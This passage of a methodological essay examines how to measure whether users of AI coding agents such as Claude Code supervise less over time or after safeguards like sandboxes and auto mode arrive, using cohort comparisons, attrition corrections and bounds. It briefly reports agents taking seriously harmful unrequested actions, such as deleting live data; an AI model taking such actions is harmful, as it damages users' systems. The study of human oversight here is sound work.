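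They also compared the agents' code with code written by people for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' code and 37.8% of the human code. By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, and by July approval of the agents' code had risen to 41.7%. This is good evidence that reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But the comparison can't show whether reviewers got used to the agents or the agents got better, since either would raise approval of the agents' code alone. It also uses monthly averages rather than tracking individual reviewers, because only 26 reviewers had enough agent reviews in both periods.

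A comparison between agents has the same weakness. Among people who reviewed the work of more than one agent, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers changed, but note that the test has little statistical power. All four main agents received updates during 2025, so the similar rises could also mean that they all improved.

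### Testing the claim about experience and date

Yu and colleagues base their claim that experience rather than date drives the shift on a separate regression for each reviewer. Each regression predicts approval from the calendar date and the number of reviews the person had done so far. They could fit this model for 343 people. They report average coefficients of +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for date, and conclude that "experience carries the signal".

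The experience and date coefficients are not comparable, because the first is per review and the second is per day. Measured per 30 days, the date coefficient would be −0.21, which is opposite in sign to the experience coefficient and larger in magnitude, even though nothing about the reviewers or the model would have changed.

The individual estimates are also very imprecise. The model has to estimate three numbers for each reviewer, but the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, about six of them approvals at the overall approval rate. A reviewer's review count and the date always rise together, so only irregularities in her pace separate them. When two predictors are this closely related, a model can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one with little effect on the fit. A few extreme cases can then dominate the average. The results show some sign of this.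 If the average experience coefficient applied to someone who began by approving 28% of reviews, and date had no effect, she would be approving about 69% by her seventeenth review. The actual rate was 42% even in the last tenth.

The signs of the coefficients are harder to dismiss. The experience coefficient was positive for 65% of the 343 reviewers, which would be very unlikely if the signs were random, while the date coefficient was positive for 46%. The model could not be fitted to another 52 reviewers who never approved anything and 5 who always did. With them included in the total, reviewers with a positive experience coefficient are still a majority, at about 56% of all 400. A steady improvement in the agents would not produce this majority.

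But two other things could be mistaken for an effect of experience. First, Yu and colleagues count reviews, and a single pull request can receive several. A reviewer might comment on a pull request in the morning, ask for changes at noon and approve it in the evening. Her review count has then risen by two on the same date, so the regression will attribute the approval to experience. Keeping only the first review of each pull request would remove this problem. Second, the regression assumes a straight-line effect of date. If the agents improved faster towards the end of the period, when reviewers were perhaps also seeing more of their work, the regression would attribute to the review count the part of the improvement that a straight line misses.

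The biggest gap is that Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the code, which they call a crucial limitation. They say they can't establish causality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. They found that pull requests stayed about the same size, but a 50-line change can be good or bad. They also note that their data cover only public projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so reviewers inside companies may behave differently.

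Independent experts could fill much of this gap by rating a random sample of the early and late code without knowing its date or the original decision. If quality had stayed the same while approvals rose, better agents would no longer be a good explanation for the rise. Yu and colleagues could also pool the reviewers and compare those who had already done many reviews with those who had done few, for the same agent on the same date. An improvement in the agent would then affect both groups. The comparison would still depend on why some people had done more reviews than others, including when they had started.

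## Comparing users who joined before and after a launch at equal experience

Comparing people with different amounts of experience on the same date can isolate the effect of experience. To isolate the effect of a safeguard, an analyst can instead compare people with the same amount of experience on different dates, some of whom joined before the launch and some after it. Any difference between the two groups is then not due to experience, but it still includes the effect of everything else that changed between the two dates. The analyst can use cohorts from before the launch to estimate roughly how large that effect is.

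### The cohort-by-tenure table

Take the invented maker from the last two sections, and suppose that experience lowers its users' review rate by 4 points a month, the calendar lowers it by 1, and joining date makes no difference. This time the maker launches a sandbox for everyone in July, and the sandbox lowers every user's review rate by another 5 points from then on. If January is month 0, July is month 6. With *a* for months of tenure and *p* for the calendar month,

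review rate = 60 − 4*a* − *p*, less 5 if *p* is 6 or more.

Each column in this table is a month of tenure, instead of a calendar month as in the earlier table, so everyone in a column is equally experienced. Unmarked figures are from before the launch. A dagger (†) marks figures for users who joined before the launch and had the sandbox by that month, and a double dagger (‡) marks figures for users who have had it since they joined.

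| Joined | Tenure 0 | Tenure 1 | Tenure 2 | Tenure 3 | Tenure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November | 62% | 57% | 52% | 47% | 42% |
| December | 61% | 56% | 51% | 46% | 41% |
| January | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| February | 59% | 54% | 49% | 44% | 39% |
| March | 58% | 53% | 48% | 43% | 33%† |
| April | 57% | 52% | 47% | 37%† | 32%† |
| May | 56% | 51% | 41%† | 36%† | 31%† |
| June | 55% | 45%† | 40%† | 35%† | 30%† |
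| July | 49%‡ | 44%‡ | 39%‡ | 34%‡ | 29%‡ |

The launch cuts diagonally through the table, because each later cohort reaches July with one month less experience.

Each row follows the same users over time. The May cohort reviewed 51% of prompts in June and 31% in September, a fall of 20 points. Three months of ordinary decline account for 15 of those points and the sandbox for the other 5, so attributing the whole fall to the sandbox would overstate its effect by a factor of four.

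Comparing all the cohorts on a single date requires reading the table diagonally. In September, the May, June and July cohorts reviewed 31%, 35% and 39%, respectively. These figures can't show the effect of the sandbox because all three cohorts had it by then.

Each column compares users with equal tenure. After two months, the March cohort, which had no sandbox, reviewed 48% of prompts, and the July cohort, which had one, reviewed 39%. This 9-point gap is closer to the sandbox's true effect but still too large, because the July cohort reached two months of tenure four months later than the March cohort.

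### Correcting the gap with earlier cohorts

The November and March cohorts also joined four months apart, and neither had the sandbox at two months of tenure. At that point they reviewed 52% and 48%, a gap of 4 points. Subtracting this from the 9-point gap between the March and July cohorts leaves 5 points as the sandbox's effect.

The correction works without separating the effects of joining date and calendar date. Four months of net drift, 4(π + γ), appears in both gaps, and the subtraction removes it whole. The three rival explanations in the earlier table disagreed about tenure, calendar and cohort, but all of them had a net drift of −1 point a month, so all of them would give 5 points here. The calculation is

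39 − 2 × 48 + 52 = −5,

which is a second difference of the kind that usage records can determine, taken across cohorts at a fixed tenure.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because any error in the March figure counts twice. If all three averages are equally uncertain, the margin of error is about 1.7 times that of the uncorrected gap. Fitting a straight line through all six cohorts that reached two months of tenure without the sandbox and extending it to July reduces the ratio to about 1.2.

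A harder limit is that the cohorts must be further apart when the users being studied have more experience. The analyst can compare the July cohort's first month with the June cohort's, but the latest cohort to reach two months without the sandbox joined in April. In general, at *a* months of tenure, the nearest usable cohort joined *a* + 1 months before the first cohort to start with the safeguard. Studying people with a year of experience therefore requires comparing cohorts 13 months apart, plus another cohort 13 months earlier for the correction. As a result, the method works best for newcomers and least well for the experienced users who auto-approve the most.

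### A precedent from retirement savings

Economists have studied workplace pensions for decades by comparing employees at equal tenure. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) examined a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan on 1 April 1998. Employees hired earlier still had to sign up themselves. In June 1999, 86% of those hired in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before.

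That comparison understates the effect, because participation rises with tenure and the earlier hires had had an extra year to sign up. When they had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, as the new hires had in June 1999, 37% of them were in the plan. At equal tenure, the gap was 49 percentage points instead of 37.

The company also dropped a one-year waiting period for joining the plan on the day it introduced automatic enrollment. Madrian and Shea therefore compared two cohorts hired before that day, only one of which had faced the full wait, at 15 to 27 months of tenure. Participation was 48.7% and 49.4%, so the waiting period seems to have made little difference. These figures can also serve as an earlier-cohort correction. Employees hired a year apart differed by less than a percentage point when neither group had been enrolled automatically, so ordinary drift between cohorts is very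 unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points. However, this comparison comes from a later stage of tenure than the main one, and Madrian and Shea themselves call it not completely untainted.

A single column of such a table can mislead. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* plots the share of workers who had ever participated in a plan against months since hire. At one month, the share was about 9% among people hired under automatic enrollment at a 6% contribution rate and about 25% among those hired before automatic enrollment. Viewed alone, these figures could seem to show that the policy discouraged saving. By the second month, the share under automatic enrollment had risen to about 95%, presumably because the enrollments took a few weeks to go through.

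### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if the net drift between March and July equals the drift between November and March. It also requires that nothing else new reached the July cohort, that the March cohort didn't change its behavior in anticipation of the launch, and that the maker counted reviews the same way throughout.

Suppose the second requirement fails because the maker upgrades the model in August, and the upgrade lowers everyone's review rate by 3 points. The July cohort reaches two months of tenure in September, so it reviews 36% of prompts instead of 39%. Its gap from the March cohort is then 12 points, and the corrected estimate is 8 points instead of 5. At zero months of tenure, which the July cohort passed before the upgrade, the estimate is still 5. An analyst who sees the estimate grow from 5 to 8 might well attribute the growth to users relaxing as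 they got used to the sandbox, rather than to the upgrade.

People who joined in August can help settle this, because in their first month they have not had time to get used to the sandbox. If the sandbox's effect grows with exposure, they should review 48% of prompts that month, the figure the original formula gives. If the cause is an upgrade that affects everybody, they should review 45%.

The mix of people who join can also vary by season. In *Do Automatic Savings Policies Actually Increase Savings?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2023) considered two kinds of comparison cohort at each firm. One was hired immediately before the policy began, which limits the effect of long-term hiring trends. The other was hired exactly a year before the new cohort, which removes seasonal differences. An agent's developer faces the same choice. Students may join in September and hobbyists over the winter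 holidays. Comparing users who joined at the same time of year accounts for this, but they will have started a year apart, and an agent can change a great deal in a year.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the study, checks whether the policy had affected the comparison cohort. It compares people hired in the last six months before the policy with those hired in the six months before that, over their first half-year in the job. Many of the later hires were still in their first months when the policy began, so they had more opportunity to react to it. There was a hint that they saved more at only two of the seven firms that introduced automatic enrollment. An analyst studying a safeguard can compare the last cohorts before its launch in the same way. If those users had already begun to review less than the trend predicts, perhaps because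 the maker had announced the sandbox in advance, they are a poor baseline.

The comparison also requires that users with equal tenure have equal experience. Madrian and Shea excluded about 900 employees from acquired companies because their recorded hiring dates were old but the company had enrolled them automatically. With agents, the opposite can happen: someone who has used an agent at work for a year and then opens a personal account will look like a newcomer. If a launch prompts many people to do this, the new cohort will include many experienced users.

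### Who joins because of the launch

Few people choose an employer for its enrollment default, but many might try an agent because it has become safer or less tedious to use. Suppose that 30% of the invented July cohort joined because of the sandbox, and that these people would have reviewed 20 points less than other newcomers on any product. They lower the cohort's average by 6 points. At two months of tenure, the cohort then reviews 33% of prompts, 15 points below the March cohort. The corrected estimate is 11 points, of which 6, more than half, are due to who joined.

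If the July launch attracted different people, earlier cohorts can't correct for the difference, because nothing drew those people to the product in March. The table's rows, which follow each cohort over time, can help because a launch in July can't change who joined in May. The May cohort's review rate falls by 10 points between June and July, 5 more than usual, which suggests an effect of 5 points. The column, which compares cohorts at equal experience, suggests an effect of 11 points. This gap gives the analyst reason to suspect that the launch attracted different people.

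She can also compare the cohorts on characteristics that the sandbox could not have changed, such as occupation, country, or how people heard of the product. A spike in sign-ups on launch day would also be a warning that the cohorts may differ. If the July cohort contains more salespeople than the March cohort, she can compare salespeople with salespeople. This deals only with differences that the maker records. Choi and colleagues found that even employees hired in the years before and after a policy often differed significantly in average age, pay or sex, and they could not rule out further, unrecorded differences.

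### Old habits and new users

The rows and columns can also give different results because existing users have habits that newcomers don't. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied how Harvard employees chose health insurance in 1986, when several new plans had recently become available. They used new enrollees as a control group because someone choosing for the first time has no existing plan to stick to. Among people aged 21 to 31, 6.4% of new enrollees had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 27.4% of those who had first enrolled before 1980. Among people aged 52 to 61, it was 24.7% compared with 50.0%. Only 3.8% of enrollees changed plans between 1985 and 1986, so the market shifted mainly through new enrollees. Some of the long-standing members may have stayed for good reasons, such as keeping a doctor they liked.

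People who supervise agents may behave similarly. A user who has read every shell command since March may keep doing so after the sandbox launches, whereas a user who joins in July never acquires the habit. Suppose the sandbox lowers newcomers' reviewing by 5 points but existing users' by only 2. The 2-point drop is the launch's effect on existing users, while the 5-point drop is closer to the sandbox's long-run effect, once most users have never worked without it.

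The gap between cohorts at equal tenure may also shrink as tenure increases. Choi and colleagues found that employees who had not been automatically enrolled in a savings plan raised their contributions faster than those who had, closing much of the gap. A method that relied on the first year of employment estimated the average effect of the savings policies at 2.6% of income, while the full estimate was 0.6%. Catching up was one reason for the difference, and others included job changes and withdrawals. Users of AI agents who joined before a launch will also find new settings eventually, so a gap measured at two months of tenure is a poor predictor of the gap at two years.

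Newcomers' tenure is also the same as their exposure time, which complicates the comparison. Suppose the corrected gap for the July cohort is 5 points at zero months of tenure, 6 at one month and 7 at two. The effect of the sandbox may grow as people get used to it, or more experienced users may simply respond to it more strongly. Data from the July cohort alone can't separate these explanations, but the May cohort had two months of tenure and no exposure when the sandbox arrived. Without the sandbox, it would have reviewed 46% of prompts in July. With the sandbox, it should review 41% if the effect depends on exposure and 39% if it depends on experience. Old habits could interfere with this test too, by making the May cohort respond less than either explanation predicts.

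### When the safeguard removes prompts

So far the sandbox has left the number of prompts unchanged, but real sandboxes remove many of them, which should also slow habituation.

Suppose that users without the sandbox answer 100 prompts a month, and that every 100 prompts lower their review rate by 4 points. Before the launch, this gives the same figures as a fall of 4 points per month of tenure. If the sandbox removes three-quarters of the prompts, the July cohort has answered 50 prompts after two months instead of 200, so experience has lowered its review rate by 2 points instead of 8. The sandbox also directly lowers the rate by 5 points, which leaves it at 45%. This is 3 points below the March cohort's rate. Because drift alone would have produced a gap of 4 points, the analyst wrongly concludes that the sandbox made people slightly more careful.

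That conclusion is right about the overall effect, which may be all that matters to a maker deciding whether to keep the sandbox. But the overall effect is a bad test of risk compensation, because slower habituation has hidden the compensation.

Comparing the cohorts after equal numbers of prompts instead requires knowing the calendar slope by itself, which the records from before the launch can't supply. The March cohort answered its two-hundredth prompt in May, when it reviewed 48% of prompts. The July cohort reached that count after eight months, in the following March, when it reviewed 33%. The gap is 15 points, but the cohorts joined 4 months apart and reached that count 10 months apart. The earlier cohorts show the net drift only when both dates move together, so the analyst can use them to correct for 4 of those 10 months but needs the calendar slope for the other 6. The sandbox lowers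 reviewing by 5 points if that slope is −1 point a month, and by 11 points if it is zero.

The safeguard also changes the mix of prompts that remain. Suppose that at two months, half of the March cohort's prompts are routine, and the cohort reviews 30% of those and 66% of the unusual ones, or 48% overall. The July cohort reviews 21% of its routine prompts and 57% of its unusual ones. If the sandbox has removed three-quarters of the routine prompts, 80% of the July cohort's remaining prompts are unusual, and its overall review rate is about 50%. That is 2 points higher than the March cohort's, even though the rate for each kind of prompt is 9 points lower. The analyst should therefore compare each kind separately or apply the March cohort's mix to both cohorts.

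### Auto mode as the default

Claude Code's auto mode is a possible candidate for this method because the date it became the default is known, but it was rolled out in stages. It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, but Anthropic had already made it available to everyone on 10 July, after the Team preview. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default also requires version 2.1.228 or later on macOS and Linux and 2.1.233 or later on Windows, and anyone with an older version still starts in manual mode.

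Each user's exposure can be dated from the day the default changed for her plan. Dating it from her first session in auto mode would bring back the problem of opt-in safeguards, because users also choose how promptly to update. People who had not yet updated when the default changed, and people who had already switched to auto mode, will dilute the estimate.

A more serious difficulty is that the change affected newcomers and experienced users differently. When a session starts in the terminal, Claude Code uses the mode specified in the launch command, or otherwise the one in the user's settings, and applies the built-in default only if neither is set. Someone who installed Claude Code in late August and changed nothing started in auto mode and saw a notice about it. Someone who had set another default months earlier kept it, though Anthropic says they might be asked once whether to switch.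 If a Team administrator had set the mode, nothing changed.

People need time to discover settings, so the share who had chosen their own mode was probably higher among experienced users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this share was 10% among users with one month of tenure and 40% among those with a year, that these users kept their mode while the rest moved to auto mode, and that moving lowers a user's reviewing by 5 points regardless of experience. The average effect would then be 4.5 points among the newer users and 3 among the experienced ones. The second average is smaller only because fewer experienced users moved, but it would look as if experience protects people from risk compensation. Dividing each average by the share who moved (90% and 60%) gives 5 points for both groups. This assumes that the change had no effect on people who kept their old setting, which may not be true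 of those who were asked whether to switch.

The move to auto mode also affected users differently depending on their previous mode. Users in manual mode lost most of their prompts, while users in bypass mode who agreed to switch gained a classifier that could block their agents' actions. The default may also have kept some newcomers out of bypass mode. In the savings study, Madrian and Shea calculated that about 12% of new employees contributed at the default rate of 3% but would otherwise have joined the plan at a different rate. If defaults have a similar effect here, some people who would have turned off all checks by their third month will still be in auto mode. An equal-tenure comparison of how many people auto-approve would count users in auto mode and bypass mode the same.

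Prompts in auto mode are not comparable with those in manual mode either, because most of the ordinary ones disappear. Some of the remaining prompts come from rules that always require the agent to ask. Others appear after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, when Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These follow a series of actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous, so a careful user should refuse them more often than typical prompts in manual mode.

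Since version 2.1.247, Anthropic has included an extra option in the manual-mode prompt for shell commands, "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Users who choose it approve the command and also stop reviewing most later ones, but a simple approval rate would count only the approval.

Some approval prompts should remain comparable after the launch. An organization can require approval for particular connected tools, and its users then see the prompt in both manual and auto mode. An administrator chose the rule, so it doesn't reflect how cautious the individual user is. The share of these prompts that people refuse, or answer within half a second, would be a much better outcome measure than the overall approval rate, though it would cover only organizations that use such rules.

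### The plans that changed later

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it left the mode optional for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through its API or a cloud provider. Later versions extend the default to every plan. Because of the delay, some newcomers joined under the old default while others joined under the new one, which can't happen when a launch covers everyone at once.

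In the invented example, suppose that business accounts don't get the sandbox in July, and that their March and July cohorts review 55% and 48% of prompts at two months of tenure. The August model upgrade affects them as it affects everyone else, so 4 points of their 7-point gap come from drift and 3 from the upgrade. Subtracting those 7 points from the 12-point gap among other users gives the true effect of 5 points, whereas the correction from earlier cohorts gave 8. The analyst now has to assume that the drift was the same for both kinds of account, instead of assuming that it was steady over time.

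That assumption is debatable for Claude Code, because a programmer at a large company answers to a security department, unlike a hobbyist on a Pro plan. Enterprise administrators could also make auto mode the default themselves during the delay. Researchers could check the assumption by comparing the two kinds of account across several pairs of cohorts from before August. It would be more believable if the gaps between cohorts had moved together in both kinds of account until then.

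### What Anthropic has compared so far

The August announcement compares manual and auto mode in real use, but by session rather than by cohort. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. The agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live system, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

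Auto mode was optional in those months, and users may have kept manual review for work where mistakes would do the most damage, as the engineer Kai did. That alone could produce a gap in the same direction. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for milder reasons, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. The classifier may well be better than the average user, as the study with planted commands suggests, but these figures are weak evidence for it. They also measure harm, which can fall even when people supervise less.

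According to the same announcement, auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. The same objection applies, because people who adopted an optional feature early may already have been more productive.

### The records a sound comparison needs

Anthropic appears to have much of the data needed for a better comparison. For each user, an analyst would need the joining date, the plan, the software version over time, and the date of every change to the default mode. For each prompt, the analyst would need the mode, the kind of action, the reason the prompt appeared, and the number of prompts the user had already answered. Outsiders could check the result if they had averages for each cohort and month of tenure, the number of users behind each average, and how many had left by that month.

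Suppose the analyst compares users three months after they joined. The first cohort to start under the new default joined between mid-August and mid-September 2026 and begins to reach three months in mid-November. The most recent cohort to reach three months under the old default began joining in mid-April 2026, and the correction also requires a cohort that began joining in mid-December 2025.

These dates could bias the correction in two ways. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's user base was growing fast early in 2026, so the people who joined in April may differ from December's newcomers by much more than August's differ from April's. Auto mode had also become available to everyone by the time the April cohort reached three months of experience, but not when the December cohort did. If having the option lowered reviewing by 1 point and making it the default lowered it by another 4, the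 correction would subtract the 1 point along with the drift, giving an estimated effect of 3. Using several earlier cohorts would show whether the drift was steady, and restricting them to people who reached three months of experience before auto mode was available would remove the 1-point error. The estimate would then cover the combined 5-point effect of the option and the default.

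## Users who leave, and averages that mislead

A cohort at three months of tenure contains only the people who are still using the agent. If careful users are more likely to stop using it than careless ones, the cohort's average review rate will fall over time, even if no individual user's review rate changes.

In an invented cohort of 2,000 users, half are careful and open the details of 80% of their prompts, while the other half open 20%. Each user's rate stays the same over time. Each month a fifth of the remaining careful users leave, perhaps because the reading is tedious, and everyone else stays.

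| Months since joining | Careful users | Other users | Average review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 800 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 2 | 640 | 1,000 | 43% |
| 3 | 512 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 12 | 69 | 1,000 | 24% |

The average falls by about 3 points a month at first and eventually levels off near 20%. Habituation would also produce an early fall that levels off. Every cohort that loses users in this way has the same curve, so the methods that separate tenure from calendar date would count the fall as an effect of tenure.

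When nobody's behavior changes, the change in the average over one month is

−(covariance of review rate and chance of leaving) / (average chance of staying).

The covariance measures how strongly the two vary together. In the first month it is 3 points. Dividing that by the average chance of staying, 0.9, gives a fall of 3.3 points in the average. If careful and careless users were equally likely to leave, the covariance would be zero, and the average would stay at 50% however many people left.

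Demographers know this problem from studies of mortality. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe a population of two groups, each with a constant risk of death. The high-risk group dies off sooner, so the death rate of the whole population falls towards that of the low-risk group, although no individual's risk has changed. Their other example is released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls the longer they have been out. Each prisoner may be growing less likely to reoffend, or there may be two kinds of prisoner, one of which soon returns to prison.

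Vaupel and Yashin point out that the same can happen with any trait related to the chance of leaving, and that departures can hide a change as well as create one. If fat fish die sooner, the average weight of a species may be the same at ages three and four even though every surviving fish gains weight. Similarly, if the invented users each reviewed about 3 points more every month, the average would stay close to 50% for a while. Vaupel and Yashin suggest suspecting hidden differences between individuals when a population's curve differs in shape from the one theory predicts for individuals. That helps little here because habituation and departures would produce curves of much the same shape.

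### Joining and leaving on Reddit

In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) found that users joining and users leaving both distorted averages on the discussion site Reddit. They analyzed 1.17 billion comments and 114 million submissions from October 2007 to December 2014, and grouped users by the year of their first post.

Between 2010 and 2014, the average length of a Reddit comment fell by 9%, but it rose by 12%, 15% and 11% among people who joined in 2008, 2009 and 2010, respectively. The overall average fell because later cohorts were much larger and wrote shorter comments. The people who stayed were writing more per comment, although the overall average alone might have suggested that users were losing interest.

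Barbosa and colleagues found that the average number of posts per active user rose with time since the first post because less active users left, not because people posted more as they gained experience. When they divided each cohort by how long its members eventually stayed, those who left early had posted less from the start, while the most active users' posting stayed about the same or declined slightly.

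By contrast, departures lowered average comment length, because people who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner. Comment length still rose over time in every group, however long its members stayed, and the rise within each cohort probably understates how much individuals changed. An analyst who finds that departures inflate one measure of supervision therefore can't assume that they inflate the others. For example, departures might raise the share of sessions on auto-approve and lower the rate of interruptions among the same users.

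The study covers only people who posted in a given month, and it treats each account as one person. But its method would transfer easily to an agent's users. Plotting Anthropic's auto-approve curve separately for people who stayed one, three and six months would show how much of the rise comes from differences between users that existed from the start.

### Six months of experience, one week of data

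*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the Economic Index report for March, compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

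Anthropic suggests that people may be learning to use Claude better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* goes further, saying that getting good results "is a skill that improves with practice". The data can't establish that. The experienced users had all joined by early August 2025, before everyone else in the sample, so a gap caused by practice would look the same as one caused by early adopters being more skilled to begin with. The sample also doesn't include anyone who joined a year ago and gave up.

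A gap of this size can arise without an extreme pattern of departures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 59%, for an average of 67%. If two-thirds of the less successful half leave within six months and everyone else stays, the average among those remaining is 71%. The average has risen 4 points without any learning, and only a third of the cohort has left.

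Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It argues that its controls rule out simple versions of them, such as experienced users bringing different kinds of task. The controls do help with that, but they still compare different people doing the same task. An experienced programmer who signed up early may get better code out of Claude than a beginner who signed up in January, for reasons unrelated to how long either has used Claude. Controlling for which model people use may also hide some real learning, because people may get better with practice at choosing the right model for a job.

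In the report, longer-standing users were also less likely to hand Claude a whole task and more likely to work through it in several rounds, contrary to Anthropic's earlier guess. This looks like the opposite of what happens in Claude Code, where experienced users auto-approve more. The products differ, and either pattern could partly reflect who joined early and who stayed, so I wouldn't try to reconcile them yet.

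Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses the length of time since sign-up differently, as a stand-in for enthusiasm about AI, because it distinguishes early adopters from later ones. Both uses are reasonable, which makes the measure hard to interpret. The June report also draws on continuous samples instead of single weeks, and links about 9,700 survey respondents to their sessions. With records like these, Anthropic could check whether people who stayed for six months were already more successful in their first month than people who left.

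### Correcting for departures

The most direct remedy is to follow the same users. An analyst can split the monthly change in a cohort's average into three parts: the change among users present in both months, the effect of users who left, and the effect of users who came back after a break. In the invented cohort's first monthly change, users present in both months reviewed 46.7% of prompts each month, so departures account for the whole fall of 3.3 points.

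Biologists use this method, which Rebke and colleagues devised, on wild animals. *Lifelong leukocyte telomere dynamics and survival in a free‐living mammal* applies it to telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. Average telomere length fell between birth and four months entirely because individual animals' telomeres shortened. It then rose, partly because animals with short telomeres disappeared from the population.

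*Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques* describes a related test, which includes both an animal's age and its average age over the study in one regression. If average age still matters, change within individuals doesn't fully explain the difference between young and old animals. For an agent's users, average tenure would also be higher among people who joined earlier, so a difference between cohorts could look like an effect of departures.

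Following the same users also has a limit, because people may leave instead of changing. Suppose half of a cohort would have gone from reviewing 80% of prompts to 60% over three months, but got bored and stopped using the agent first, while the other half never changes. The users who remain show no decline. That is correct for them, but it would poorly predict behavior at a company that requires its staff to use the agent, where bored employees can't stop using it and would review fewer prompts instead.

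A stricter version keeps only users who stayed for the whole period. In the invented cohort of 2,000, the 1,512 people who stay for three months review 40% of prompts at both the start and the end, so the false decline disappears. But this 40% rate applies only to people who stayed, and comparing it with the 50% rate for all newcomers would bring the false decline back.

An analyst can try to recover the original cohort by reweighting, which means estimating each user's chance of staying and weighting those who remain by its inverse. In the example, a careful user has a 51% chance of staying for three months, so each one who stays counts as 1.95 people, and the average returns to 50%. After a year the chance is about 7% and each remaining careful user counts as almost 15 people, so a few unusual users could distort the result.

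Reweighting also assumes that, among users with the same records, those who leave would have behaved like those who stay, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, rejects it when studying the wages of people offered job training, because the decision to work depends partly on the wage a person could earn. It is also doubtful for people who use agents. Two users may have identical records until one of them loses a day's work to a bad command and quits. If she had stayed, she would probably have reviewed far more than the other user.

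### When a safeguard changes who stays

Departures distort an equal-tenure comparison most when the safeguard affects who leaves. Suppose the invented cohort of 2,000 had no sandbox, and a later cohort, identical at the start, has one. The sandbox removes some of the tedium, so only a tenth of the careful users leave each month instead of a fifth. After three months, 729 of them remain alongside the 1,000 others, and the average review rate is 45%, compared with 40% in the earlier cohort. The sandbox seems to have made people more careful, but it hasn't changed how much anyone reviews. If it had also made every user review 5 points less, both cohorts would average 40%, and the analyst would miss the risk compensation.

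A sandbox could instead keep careless users by preventing the accidents that would have driven them away. Suppose a fifth of careful users leave each month with or without the sandbox, while a tenth of careless users leave each month without it and none leave with it. After three months, the average is 45% without the sandbox and 40% with it, so the analyst would wrongly report risk compensation.

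Correcting the gap with earlier cohorts doesn't help, because those cohorts all lost users at the old rates. The error also grows with tenure. When the sandbox keeps careful users, the error is zero at joining, 1.8 points after one month, 3.4 after two and 5 after three. An analyst could easily mistake this growth for an effect that builds with exposure. Random assignment doesn't prevent the error either, as Vaupel and Yashin warn, because groups that start identical become different if the treatment affects who remains. A sudden change among existing users on launch day is safer evidence, since few people can leave in a day.

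When the safeguard may have affected departures, the analyst can at least calculate how much those departures could change the result. Lee developed a method for this to study Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people. The government had assigned applicants at random, but wages exist only for people with jobs, and the program affected who had one. His method calculates what share of the employed trainees were working only because of the program. It then removes that share from the top of their wage distribution, and separately from the bottom, to get the lowest and highest average wages possible for the trainees who would have worked anyway.

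In the example where the sandbox keeps careful users from leaving and lowers everyone's reviewing by 5 points, 1,729 users with the sandbox stay, compared with 1,512 without it. The extra 217 are 12.6% of the sandbox users who stay. Removing the 217 of that group who review most gives an estimated effect of −5 points, and removing the 217 who review least gives +3.6. This range includes the true effect, but the analyst can't tell whether the sandbox made people more or less careful.

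The range can be much narrower, because its width depends on the difference between the two groups' departure rates, not on how many people leave. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps study, Lee had no wage for about 54% of people, yet he estimated that the program had raised wages by between 4.2% and 4.3%. The groups differed more in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, which had to remove 24% to 29% of the control group's results. For one task, the estimated effect was −4.96, and the whole range, from −7.01 to −3.34, was negative. For the other, the estimate was +0.77, but the range ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so the sign is uncertain.

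Sorting users into similar groups first can narrow the range, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains. If the analyst could sort both invented cohorts into careful and careless users, she would remove 217 of the 729 careful ones. The careful users all behave alike, so the range would shrink to a single value, −5. It would be natural to sort users by their first-month reviewing, but the later cohort had the sandbox from its first day, so the sandbox may already have affected its reviewing. Something fixed at sign-up, such as occupation, would be safer, though it would probably narrow the range less.

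Lee's method requires the two groups to be comparable at the start, and cohorts that joined months apart may not be. It also assumes that the safeguard doesn't keep some users while driving away others. If a sandbox does both, perhaps because it blocks a network address that some users need, the calculated range can miss the true effect. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the true effect is zero and the range runs from 0.02 to 1.46. Equal numbers of departures are reassuring only under the same assumption, because a sandbox could keep a hundred careful users who would otherwise have left and drive away a hundred careless ones who would otherwise have stayed. Even when the assumption holds, the range describes only people who would have stayed with or without the safeguard.

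### Sudden switches behind a gradual curve

An average can mislead even if nobody leaves. Anthropic's auto-approve curve, as noted earlier, could rise gradually even if each user switched overnight. If nobody switches back, the share of sessions on auto-approve after *n* sessions of experience is simply

the share of users who have switched by session *n*.

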